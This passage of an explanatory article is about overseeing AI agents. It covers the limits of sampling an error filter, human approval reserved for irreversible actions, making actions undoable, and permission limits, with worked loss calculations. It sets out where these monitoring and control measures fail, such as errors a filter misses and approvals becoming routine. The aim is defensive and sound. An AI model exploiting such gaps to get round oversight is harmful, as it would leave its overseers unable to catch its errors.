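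A random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions has only about a 10 percent chance of including even one error, so checking a sample that small would reveal little about the filter. Engineers can learn more by giving the filter known errors and counting how many it flags, as Anthropic did with its automated checker. But this tests only the kinds of error that the engineers thought to include. The count can also be misleading, because the 10 percent of errors that the filter misses could cause most of the harm.

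### Reducing the need to catch errors

Employers can also reserve review for actions that nobody can undo. Mitchell and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval before an agent takes a step with serious consequences, and setting clear limits on what it may do alone. If 0.8 percent of actions can't be undone, as Anthropic estimates, a person would review about 800 out of 100,000 actions instead of all of them, and could spend 125 times as long on each one in the same total time.

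Unlike the filter, this rule does not raise the error rate among the actions reviewed. If one irreversible action in 1,000 is wrong, the 800 will contain fewer than one error on average, so the reviewer still faces the prevalence effect and rarely sees the failures that would keep her checking. The rule also depends on classifying actions correctly. For example, deleting a file is reversible only if someone has a working backup.

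Engineers can make more actions reversible. For example, an agent can work on a copy of a project, move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the next day. More people then have a chance to notice an error, and they have longer to do so.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of an agent's errors and each uncaught error costs $1,000. The average loss is $500 per error. If people later discover 80 percent of the uncaught errors in time to undo them for $50 each, the average loss drops to $120. Without undoing any errors, the reviewer would have to catch 88 percent of them to get the same result. The calculation leaves out the cost of storing backups and delaying work. Being able to undo errors also does little for a programming fault that surfaces after the backups are gone, or for a password that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

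Limited permissions reduce harm even if nobody notices the error. An agent that can read a database but not change it cannot delete the records, and one with a spending limit of $100 a day cannot lose $10,000 in an afternoon. The limits make the agent less useful, because someone else has to do whatever it cannot. If the agent can ask for an exception each time, its users may soon be approving routine requests again. Permissions also cannot prevent mistakes in work the agent must be allowed to do, such as bugs in the code a coding agent writes.
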